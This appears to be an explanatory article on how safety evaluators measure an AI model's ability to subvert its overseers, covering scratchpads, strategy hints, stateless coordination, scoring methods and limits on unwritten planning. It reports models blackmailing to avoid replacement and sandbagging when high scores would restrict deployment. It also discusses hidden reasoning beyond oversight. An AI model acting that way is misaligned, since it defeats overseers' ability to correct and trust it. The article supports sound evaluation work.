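# How private scratchpads and strategy hints change measured AI subversion ability

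## What is being measured, and what help can the model be given?

Subversion ability is how well an AI model could work against its overseers if it tried. The overseers are the people or software that check the model's output and can stop it. Developers and outside researchers measure this ability in safety evaluations, where they tell a model to act against the checks in a mock setting and score how far it gets. The score depends a good deal on the resources the evaluator gives the model, which are called affordances. For example, a model has a harder job if it must plan in full view of its overseers than if it can write privately, and a model given a finished plan doesn't have to devise one. Comparing scores with and without these affordances can help show whether models fall short because they cannot find a good strategy or because they cannot carry one out.

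### Ability and inclination

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that to escape human control, an AI system would need capabilities sufficient to undermine that control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Tests of subversion ability measure only the capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits the distinction between ability and propensity to a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and adds that showing that a system can complete a task is weak evidence about when it will attempt it.

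*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of covert misbehaviour, defines propensity as whether a model engages in the behaviour voluntarily and capability as whether it can carry the behaviour out when instructed. An evaluator therefore tests propensity by setting up a situation and observing whether the model misbehaves without being told to, and tests capability by instructing it to misbehave.

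If a model never acts against its overseers, its record doesn't show whether it is unable to or is able but has never done so. Anyone deciding how far to rely on a safeguard needs to know which it is. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The instruction is meant to make the model try. Without it, the score also reflects the model's inclination. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the case of a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest.

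Openly instructing the model also avoids a dispute about tests of inclination. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Lynch, who worked on a study in which models facing replacement could resort to blackmail. He described closing off the alternatives until the harmful act was the best one left, but denied that this amounted to telling the model to do it, since the model could still accept being replaced. It is debatable whether behaviour under that much pressure reveals an inclination. Evaluators can interpret an ability score without settling that question, because they ordered the behaviour and claim nothing about what the model would do without the order.

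Instructing a model does not guarantee its full effort, though. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It is unclear how much this distorts scores. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test and acting on that recognition, and cites work in which only five of twenty-five models changed their compliance by more than 1 percent. It is safest to treat a score obtained under instruction as the minimum the model could achieve with the help it had.

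### What a model can write and what it can remember

A language model produces its output in small pieces of text, with a limited amount of computation for each. If it writes out intermediate steps, later pieces can build on earlier ones. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, tends to improve accuracy on complex tasks and give readers some indication of how the model reached its answer. In a test of subversion, writing out a plan can help the model, but it also lets overseers read the plan. Evaluators can forbid written reasoning, a condition researchers label "no-CoT", or allow it and make it private.

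Memory is the other constraint. Most tests treat the model as stateless, meaning that each run carries nothing over from other runs. Apart from what the model learned in training, a run can use only the information in its prompt, which can be very limited. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of models in a survival game called ALEM and wrote a new prompt for every step. The prompt's record of the past consisted of the model's last eight observations and actions, recent messages from teammates, and whatever the model had written in a private scratchpad.

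Other experimenters give the model more help. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested models at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits in players' hidden hands, and kept one session open for up to 100 rounds. The model received the result of each round before the next began, so, unlike a stateless player, it had information it could use to learn an opponent's habits.

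A task can also require memory that is private. In hangman, the player who picks the secret word needs to keep it where the guesser cannot see it. A model whose only record is the open conversation has no such place. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) is subtitled "On the Necessity of a Private Working Memory for Language Agents".

### The four conditions

A small card game can illustrate all the kinds of help. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The bettor draws a high or a low card with equal chance, and the opponent holds a card in between. The bettor may show the cards at once or bet one more chip. If the bettor bets, the opponent either folds and loses the pot or matches the chip and sees the cards.

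The bettor should obviously bet every high card. The low card is harder. A bettor who never bluffs breaks even in the long run, because an opponent who notices will fold to every bet. A bettor who always bluffs breaks even too, because the opponent will match every bet. The best plan is to bluff with one low card in three, which earns a third of a chip per hand on average whatever the opponent does:

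- if the opponent always folds: ½ × 1 + ½ × (⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 1) = ⅓
- if the opponent always matches: ½ × 2 + ½ × (−⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1) = ⅓

Game theorists call a plan like this, which picks actions at random with set probabilities, a mixed strategy. Strategy generation is working out the figure of one in three, and execution is bluffing at that rate without a pattern the opponent could learn. Someone can have one skill without the other. A good mathematician may derive the figure but then bluff predictably on every third low card, while a beginner who has never seen the derivation can follow the strategy perfectly by rolling a die.

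A team could also share the bettor's seat. Each member would play one hand and leave without telling the next anything, which would make the team stateless. The organiser could help the members in different ways.

| Condition | What each card player has | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | No plan, and any thinking must be aloud, within the opponent's hearing | Find a plan without giving it away, match team-mates, play |
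| Private scratchpad | A notepad that nobody else can read | Find a plan, match team-mates, play |
| Shared notes | A sheet that all team-mates can read | Settle on one plan for the team, play |
| Supplied strategy | A slip with the best plan: bet every high card, bluff one low card in three | Play |

A player given a strategy hint gets more help than the unaided player but less than the player with the slip. The hint might advise bluffing now and then, without giving a figure. The unaided condition also differs from a no-CoT test, in which the model can't write anything before its answer. An unaided model can write as much as it likes, as long as others can read it. A "private" scratchpad is hidden from the other parties in the test, but the evaluator can usually read it afterwards.

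Evaluators can combine these aids, for instance by giving the model both the strategy and a scratchpad. Either aid could then explain a higher score, and evaluators can tell which only by comparing results as they change one aid at a time.

A capability score is hard to use without a statement of what help the model was given. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the prompts, tools and other help is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites a finding from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that on certain agentic tasks such differences in help mattered much more than differences between model versions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference rather than a direct measurement, and that it presupposes some theory of what being capable at the task means. For subversion ability, the test conditions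 are a large part of that theory.

### Three demands on a stateless player

A stateless model that acts against its overseers over many runs must find a good plan each time, act at the right frequencies, and match what its other copies do without communicating with them. Griffin lists these requirements in *Subversion Strategy Evaluation*, a talk on a December 2024 study he wrote with Alex Mallen and others. Redwood Research's *Measuring whether AIs can statelessly strategize to subvert security measures* (2024) also covers this study. It found that models of that year, such as Claude 3.5, did poorly at such tasks but significantly better with planning documents or other help. Those models are now nearly two years old.

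Finding the plan takes reliability as much as cleverness. In the card team, it does not help much if one member works out the right figure and the next, starting from scratch, arrives at one in two.

Acting at the right frequency is also difficult, because no member of the team knows how often the others have bluffed. Nobody can correct the running total, so each member must decide at random each time. Models do not always randomize, even when they have a memory. In the Liar's Poker sessions, Dewey and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, chose their bids deterministically from probability calculations and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. A program trained for the game won 60 percent of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55 percent against o3. Predictable bidding may not fully explain these results, since GPT-4.1 was also vague about the probabilities.

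*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model can easily coordinate with identical copies of itself. In the paper's game Cat & Dog, one player sees an animal and the partner must guess which it is, for 10 points if right and minus 10 if wrong. The first player can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, but the pair have never agreed what the light means. The sound choice is to give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that the partner sees the animal too. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When the prompt added that the partner was an identical instance of the same model, the figure fell to about 5 percent, and the model began switching on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

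The problem persists in some newer models. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

The players here lack a convention, and a convention can be very short. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. By convention, a player who thinks that several of her cards may be playable plays the leftmost one. One line in shared notes would be enough to establish this.

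### Evidence from tasks without an overseer

There are few direct measurements of subversion ability, so most of the evidence below comes from games, puzzles and memory tests with no overseer. A review of the wider field, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), concludes that current and near-term models may have some of the relevant properties, but that the claim needs stronger and more consistent evidence. It attributes the weak evidence to immature evaluation science and warns against reading it as a sign of low risk.

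Such tasks are useful because a designer can remove most of what is unrelated to the ability in question, and can often calculate the best play exactly. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) uses Hanabi because the game is purely cooperative, so reasoning about a partner is not mixed with deception, as it would be in poker. The survival game of Tessera and colleagues scores ordinary progress and coordinated work separately. On its hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8 percent of the available reward for ordinary progress and 4.2 percent for coordination, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 and 17.5 percent. A single overall score would have obscured that the models differ much more on coordination than on ordinary progress.

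Failure on such a task tells us more than success about how a model would do in a test with an overseer. Hayler and colleagues call strong performance on their simple games "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world, and a model that can match its copies in Cat & Dog may still fail when the task is longer and the best plan is less clear. Failure is not conclusive either, because some of what looks like a missing ability in a small game may be a reaction to its wording. When the experimenters renamed the signals from "light on" and "light off" to a red and a blue light, without changing any payoffs, the GPT models removed the wall more often. A weakness that recurs across differently built tasks therefore deserves more weight than a striking failure in one.

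## How can scores show whether strategy or execution is the limit?

If a model scores higher when the prompt includes the best strategy, it was not reliably finding that strategy by itself. If the score stays low, the limit is something else, most likely execution. The comparison works only if the model version, rules, scoring and number of attempts stay the same, because a change in any of them could also change the score.

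### Putting scores on one scale

One task may count chips and another solved problems, so raw results are hard to compare. Evaluators can convert them to a common scale:

scaled score = (model's result − ordinary play) ÷ (best result − ordinary play)

The "best result" is the result of executing the best strategy perfectly. It therefore scores 1, and ordinary play scores 0. In a test of subversion, ordinary play means doing the assigned work without acting against the overseers. The evaluator subtracts the result of ordinary play because a model may cause some harm through honest mistakes.

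In the card game described earlier, a bettor who never bluffs breaks even, and the best plan earns a third of a chip per hand. If the bettor bluffs with half of the low cards, an observant opponent will match every bet, and the bettor will earn a quarter of a chip per hand, for a scaled score of 0.75. If the bettor bluffs with only one low card in six, the opponent does better by folding to every bet, and the bettor earns a sixth of a chip per hand, for a score of 0.5.

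A model scores below 0 if it does worse than ordinary play, and it can score above 1 if the "best" strategy is only the best one the evaluator knows.

If a model scores 0.4 unaided and 0.7 with the best strategy in its prompt, the 0.3 increase is an estimate of what it lost by not finding the strategy. The remaining 0.3 below a perfect score of 1 is an estimate of what it loses in execution.

### Contest problems with and without the plan

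Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, applied this logic to programming contests. They collected 83 problems from seven contests between 2017 and 2025, and avoided the major public contest sites to lower the risk that models had seen the problems in training. Each problem came with an editorial, an expert's plain-language explanation of an algorithm that solves it.

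Nineteen models attempted each problem once in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the problem. In the second, they wrote their own editorial and then a program based on it. In the third, they received the expert's editorial. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests within the time and memory limits.

| Problems solved | No plan | Own written plan | Expert's plan |
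|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

These percentages can be used directly as scaled scores, since a model that solves nothing gets 0 and one that solves everything gets 1. GPT-5 failed 27 problems without a plan and 14 with the expert's plan, so strategy accounts for about half of its shortfall. The average model gained 14.5 points from the expert's plan but was still 62.3 points short of a perfect score. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining shortfall was larger than the gain from the plan. On the simplest reading, execution limited these models more than strategy did, though all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

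DeepSeek-R1's results complicate that reading. It solved two more problems with its own plans than with the expert's, which would be surprising if the expert's plans left only the coding to do. A difference of two problems could be chance, but Hadhoud and colleagues also noticed that the experts' editorials assume familiarity with contest methods, while the models' own plans are longer and spell out the steps. When one model implemented another model's plan, it sometimes did better than with the expert's. So some of the shortfall probably comes from how the plan is worded.

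An experienced competitor also read 22 of the plans that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for one contest, and judged 15 of them correct. Twelve of those 15 led to working programs, and none of the seven incorrect plans did. By this count, faulty strategy explains seven failures and faulty execution three, the reverse of the pattern in the averages. The sample is small and both models were among the stronger ones, so both results can be right. They show that whether strategy or execution is the limit can differ between models and between sets of problems.

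### Two kinds of help and the order of adding them

A test with one aid needs two conditions, but a test with two needs four because the evaluator has to try neither aid, each aid alone, and both together. The scaled scores below are invented.

| | No strategy | Strategy supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No scratchpad | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Private scratchpad | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The strategy's measured gain depends on whether the scratchpad is also available. The strategy raises the score from 0.10 to 0.15 without the scratchpad and from 0.25 to 0.40 with it. An evaluator who adds the strategy first will therefore credit it with 0.05 and the scratchpad with 0.25, while one who adds the scratchpad first will credit each aid with 0.15. Both measure correctly and find the same total gain of 0.30, but only the first would conclude that the strategy hardly matters.

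Here, the strategy hint and the scratchpad together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because the model can't keep track of a long plan unless it has somewhere to write. The scratchpad also changes the estimate of the execution limit. The model falls 0.85 short of perfect play with the strategy alone and 0.60 short with both aids. The difference of 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale, looked like poor execution but was due to a lack of working space.

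One way to divide the gain between the two aids is to average what each adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The strategy then gets (0.05 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.10, and the scratchpad gets (0.15 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.20. Added to the unaided score of 0.10, these give the model's score of 0.40 with both aids. Neither aid accounts for the remaining 0.60 of the scale.

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. For any number of aids *n*, the value of aid *i* is

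φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of the other aids, |S| is the number of aids in it and v(S) is the score with those aids. The sum runs over every S, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the aids in S come before *i*. With two aids, both fractions are one half. The number of conditions doubles with each added aid, so three aids require eight conditions and four require sixteen.

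*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each module used either a weak model, Llama 3 8B, or a stronger one, and the study ran all sixteen combinations. On mathematics problems, replacing Llama 3 8B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four modules raised the success rate from 18.0 to 83.4 percent. The action module contributed 44.2 percentage points of that gain and the planning module 3.8, averaged over every order in which the modules could be replaced.

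The algebra results show that testing an aid only by itself can mislead. The better planner alone lowered the success rate from 21.6 percent to 18.4 percent, but combining it with the better action module raised the rate to 63.2 percent. The models date from 2024, so these figures help illustrate the method but are weak evidence of present abilities.

An aid can switch from harmful to harmless depending on which other aids the model has. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model search tools for answering questions that required several facts. Liu then added instructions to reason in a set structure, instructions to reflect after each step, or both. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with the correct answer, the model averaged 0.233 over ten runs with tools alone, 0.215 with structured reasoning, 0.193 with reflection and 0.220 with both. Reflection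 lowered the score by 0.040 by itself but raised it by 0.005 when added to structured reasoning.

Only the drop of 0.040 is clearly larger than the variation between runs. In a single run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, reflection raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. An aid that hurts one model may therefore help another, so evaluators should be wary of assuming that its measured effect will hold for a new model. In a preliminary test, Liu also found that moving instructions within the prompt could change scores substantially. Evaluators should keep the position of each instruction fixed so that they don't mistake the effect of a layout change for the effect of an aid.

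The average over orders also has a weakness, since it may not match any situation of interest. In the invented example, the strategy's relevant value is 0.15 if the model will have a private scratchpad in actual use and 0.05 if it won't. If evaluators publish all four scores, readers can pick the comparison that fits their case.

### How a correct hint can lower a score

Imagine a task with two workable plans, on which a failed attempt earns nothing. The best plan is worth 1.0, but it is long and the model completes it only 30 percent of the time. A simpler plan is worth 0.5, and the model completes it 90 percent of the time. The average scores are:

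- best plan: 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.30
- simpler plan: 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45

A model that chooses the simpler plan without a hint scores 0.45. If the evaluator supplies the best plan, which is longer, and the model follows it, the score falls to 0.30, even though the hint was correct and the model did as well as it could. The longer plan is the better choice only when the model can complete it more than 45 percent of the time.

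A score of 0.30 after a hint therefore suggests that the model loses 0.70 through poor execution, but only for the demanding plan. With the simpler plan, the model loses only 0.05 through failed attempts, and the other 0.50 is missing because the plan is worth half as much. Evaluators can separate these effects by supplying each plan in its own condition and adding a condition in which the model chooses between them. The highest of these scores is the best estimate of a lower bound on the model's ability.

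Hints have lowered scores in real tests, though for a different reason. *FormalMATH* (2025) tested specialised proof-writing models from DeepSeek on proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The models did worse when prompted with a plain-language outline of the solution than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In one failed proof that the paper examines, the outline had the right goal but left out parameters and case distinctions that Lean requires.

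Later systems have done better with such outlines. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes nine hard problems that a proof-writing system failed to solve in any of 4 to 12 runs. When the researchers seeded its initial blueprint with a plain-language proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved all nine. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), three models passed 20 of 63 attempts when they first wrote their own plain-language proof, and 10 of 63 when they did not. The models and methods differ from those in *FormalMATH*, so it is hard to say which change made the outlines useful. Still, these results show that if a hint lowers scores on one kind of task, it may not do so for every system.

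A hint can also lead a model to drop a useful check. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that hints about a database's structure slightly raised the average result on one difficult question, from 5.84 to 7.33 correct out of 30. But one model, Qwen3 235B, began wrongly capitalising values that the instructions gave in lower case, apparently because it now followed the usual database conventions. It also stopped checking its assumptions against the data. Without the hints, it had made this check in only 15 of 480 attempts, but those attempts had nearly always succeeded.

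### What else the shortfall can contain

A model that falls short after receiving the strategy may have executed it poorly or misunderstood the hint. To find out which, the evaluator can add a condition in which the model first restates the plan and says what it would do in a few specific situations. If those answers are wrong, the model did not understand the plan, and if they are right but it still plays incorrectly, poor execution is the likelier cause. In a game of chance, the evaluator can similarly ask the model how often it should take each action before asking it to play at those frequencies.

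*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used this kind of check in a game of repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. Gemma 2 27B had to calculate a value for each option and then act on its calculations. Its written reasoning was correct 89 percent of the time, but its choices did not match that reasoning.

However, a stated plan is an imperfect guide to what a model will do. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests models on experiments in simulated laboratories, compares each model's written plan with its later decisions. Decisions stated in full in the plan earned 87 percent of the available score, but decisions the plan didn't mention still earned 62 percent. Eleven fully stated decisions lost points. In nine of these, the model carried out the decision as planned but lost points when it interpreted its results or wrote its report. The evaluator would have to score those later steps separately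 to find the fault.

Very weak models may be unable to use a hint at all. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave a family of models increasingly large parts of the worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with the final answers removed. The smaller models solved at most 12 percent of the problems even when shown the whole solution. For more capable models, accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, but hints taken from the start of the solution had little effect until they covered most of it. If a single partial hint changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that strategy is not the problem. Testing several sizes of hint would give a clearer answer.

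A zero may also reflect refusal, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that fails at it. The evaluator can count refusals separately and add a matched task with the same structure but harmless content. A model that completes the harmless version can evidently carry out the steps. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models refused many hazardous-knowledge questions that they had answered correctly in multiple-choice form. A model may therefore score differently on multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same knowledge.

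A model may also underperform deliberately. One check is a forced-choice version of the task, where a score well below chance would mean that the model could identify the right answers and avoided them. A score that isn't well below chance does not rule out deliberate underperformance, since *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

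A hint can make the shortfall look too small if it gives away part of the execution along with the strategy. In coding tests, for example, a hint may name the functions that the finished program should contain. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) recommends judging hints by what they disclose as well as by how much they improve the score. Evaluators can follow this advice by adding a condition in which the hint describes the plan without any implementation details.

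Finally, the difference between two conditions may be chance. To check, researchers can run more attempts and repeat one condition unchanged. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave two recent models 255 riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from an online forum, once with the puzzle authors' hints and once without. Only 40 of the puzzles had hints, so the other 215 served as an unchanged repeat.

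On the puzzles that had hints added, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44.7 percent without the hints and 55.3 percent with them, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 35.0 and 50.0 percent. On the unchanged puzzles, neither model's total moved by more than 1.4 points, partly because there were more of these puzzles. About one in ten of them still switched between solved and unsolved. At that rate, chance alone would typically shift a set of 40 puzzles by about two puzzles, or 5 points. The hints made a difference of four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Claude Opus 5.5, so they probably helped both models, but the sample is too small to show how much they helped or which model gained more.

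## How much can a model plan without writing anything down?

Without a private scratchpad or strategy hints, a model can keep a plan private only by working it out in the computation that produces its text. Researchers study this ability with no-CoT tests, in which the model must answer without writing out its reasoning first. Theory and experiments both suggest that models can plan a little in this way, roughly as much as a person could in a few minutes.

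### Why written reasoning extends a computation

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed series of layers. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the model runs the text so far through all the layers once, in what is called a forward pass. Within a layer, the model can process thousands of tokens at the same time, but each layer needs the results of the one before it. A forward pass can therefore do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

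A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer can return to the first layer and the model can continue from there. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering has 1,000 more passes to build on its earlier results than one that must answer immediately.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between one human-readable point and the next. To calculate it, they break the network down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as additions and multiplications. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the network can add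 two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

They give the example of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- first layer: multiply by a weight, apply a simple function = 2 steps
- second layer: multiply, add four products, apply the function = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps
- output: multiply, add four products = 1 + 2 = 3 steps

The depth of this network is at most 9. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same method gives an upper bound of

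11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. A longer prompt hardly changes the figure, since doubling its length adds only 20 steps. A larger model doesn't gain depth in proportion to its size either. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B but only 2.6 times the depth.

These are steps of arithmetic, and a single step of reasoning may need many of them. The bound rules out computations that need more steps, but it doesn't show that a model can make good use of the steps it has. It also assumes that people can understand the written tokens, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of "interpretable".

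Other designs could allow far more hidden reasoning. If a model fed its internal state back into itself instead of writing words, its opaque depth would grow with every unwritten step. If it could also store those states in a lasting memory that nobody could read, its opaque depth would have no fixed bound. A memory made of readable text leaves the opaque depth unchanged, so a scratchpad that persists between turns gives the model more room to reason, but anyone with access to the scratchpad can read that reasoning.

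### Which problems need a written chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied which problems a transformer can solve without its chain of thought. They call a computation shallow if its number of sequential steps stays constant as the problem gets larger. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow computation can reach on it. If the ceiling is below 1, three theorems apply to every transformer, however its developers trained it:

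- If someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as a row of dots, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- No shallow computation can write the chain of a model that scores above the ceiling, or even come close, so the steps in that chain must build on one another.
- When the chain is complete, a shallow computation can read the answer from it. The long sequential work therefore happens in the chain and not in the final answer.

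One experiment used a problem about an object that can be in 60 orientations. The model receives a list of rotations and must name the final orientation. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When filler or random text replaced these notes, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

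Networks trained to answer without notes could handle only short lists of rotations. Accuracy collapsed at 16 rotations for a network with two layers and at 64 for one with four, while a network with eight layers still scored 89 percent at 64. Networks that wrote down only some of the intermediate orientations did no better than chance.

Much larger models also depended on written reasoning. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 62 percent of problems with four rotations when it could reason in writing, and at most 3 percent when it couldn't. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, four open models lost 52 to 60 percentage points when the researchers replaced their reasoning with filler. They still solved 13 to 33 percent of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. The loss was about the same at every size, so the larger models solved more problems without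 written reasoning but were no less dependent on it for the rest.

The theorems concern what happens as problems grow, so they don't rule out a short plan that fits within a model's layers. They also give only an upper limit on accuracy, and real models can fall well below it. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, gave GPT-5.2 three simple algorithmic problems:

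- deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros
- deciding whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last number, make a multiple of a given number
- deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another

The experiment used 500 instances at each of six sizes, from 5 to 101 items. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size.

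Limited depth can't explain the failure to compare the numbers of ones and zeros, because a shallow computation can do this. The circuits that He and colleagues use to define the ceiling even include a component that takes a majority vote. Tomlinson and colleagues instead point to a limit on how much information a transformer can bring together while producing one token. In a simplified mathematical model with this limit, they prove that the number of reasoning tokens needed for each of the three problems grows at least in proportion to the problem's size.

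GPT-5.2 could find the largest number in a list almost perfectly without written reasoning. The number-matching and path problems were harder. When the model had to reason in its visible output, writing up to 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy it lost without written reasoning, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect results even at the largest problem size.

Planning often resembles the path problem, since a planner must find a series of moves that leads from the current situation to a goal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve a standard form of planning in which each action may have several possible outcomes. This gives a theoretical reason to expect models to have trouble devising long strategies without writing anything down.

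### How far ahead models plan

A model may plan without writing its plan down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose suitable words before it. Their simplest test asks a model to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" correctly, the model must already represent the word "accountant".

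Of the five Qwen-3 models studied most closely, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made models less likely to choose "an". Strengthening those features in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely. This is good evidence that the plan affected the choice, but the plan extended only a word or so ahead. The larger models completed a rhyming couplet more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it.

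*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested longer plans with a puzzle in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The model gets a list of connections and the name of one endpoint, and must immediately name the first stop on the path to it. All the paths look alike from the centre, so the model must trace the connections between the centre and the endpoint.

| Model and conditions | Longest path solved above chance |
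|---|---|
| Small transformer trained only on the puzzle | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Best models trained on shorter paths, then tested on longer ones | 8 steps |
| Models trained to write out their reasoning | 20 steps, the most tested |

The figures for unwritten planning rest on a lenient standard, because a model only had to beat guessing by a statistically significant margin for at least one number of paths. By that standard, GPT-5.4 managed five steps without solved examples.

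Models trained on the puzzle could also carry out a method on longer paths than those on which they could discover it. Models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step paths could then solve some longer ones. However, they discovered the method during training, over many examples, which is a different task from devising a plan for a new situation once training is over.

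Execution was also limited. Of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers, 95 percent were stops on the correct path, so it had apparently found the path but not traced it all the way back to the first stop.

Another study, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of planning in models that were free to write. It used probes, which are small networks trained to predict a model's answer from its internal state. One of the twelve tasks was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. As the model counted in writing, the probe's accuracy stayed close to 50 percent until the model reached the last digit. It then jumped to 94 percent for Qwen3-32B and 97 percent for a smaller model trained on the tasks.

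On questions of general knowledge or common sense, the probes often found hints of the answer at the very start of the reasoning. These early predictions were usually less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, which suggests they reflected a rough impression rather than a finished plan.

A model that can write down its count has little need to calculate the result in advance, so this study shows how far ahead models usually plan rather than how far they could. A probe can also miss information that the model has or, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, find information that the model doesn't use. Tests that force an immediate answer are therefore better evidence of how far ahead a model can plan.

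### Measuring the limit in human time

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff expressed the limit as a no-CoT time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model solves with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. The study covered 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and software tool use. Some questions required a single token, while others required longer answers or several turns. The researchers wrote prompts for each benchmark and restricted the output format so that models couldn't reason in writing before answering.

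The analysis required knowing how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Recorded times were available for some benchmarks, and small trials provided them for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times.

Because estimates of human solving time could be wrong, they also measured difficulty by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used. It tried each question eight times, and they recorded the fewest tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, but report that the tested models rarely solved these without reasoning.

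For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × ln t))

Here t is the human time, and the data determine a and b. The chance of success is one half when a = b × ln t, so the time horizon is e^(a/b). A larger b means that the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs.

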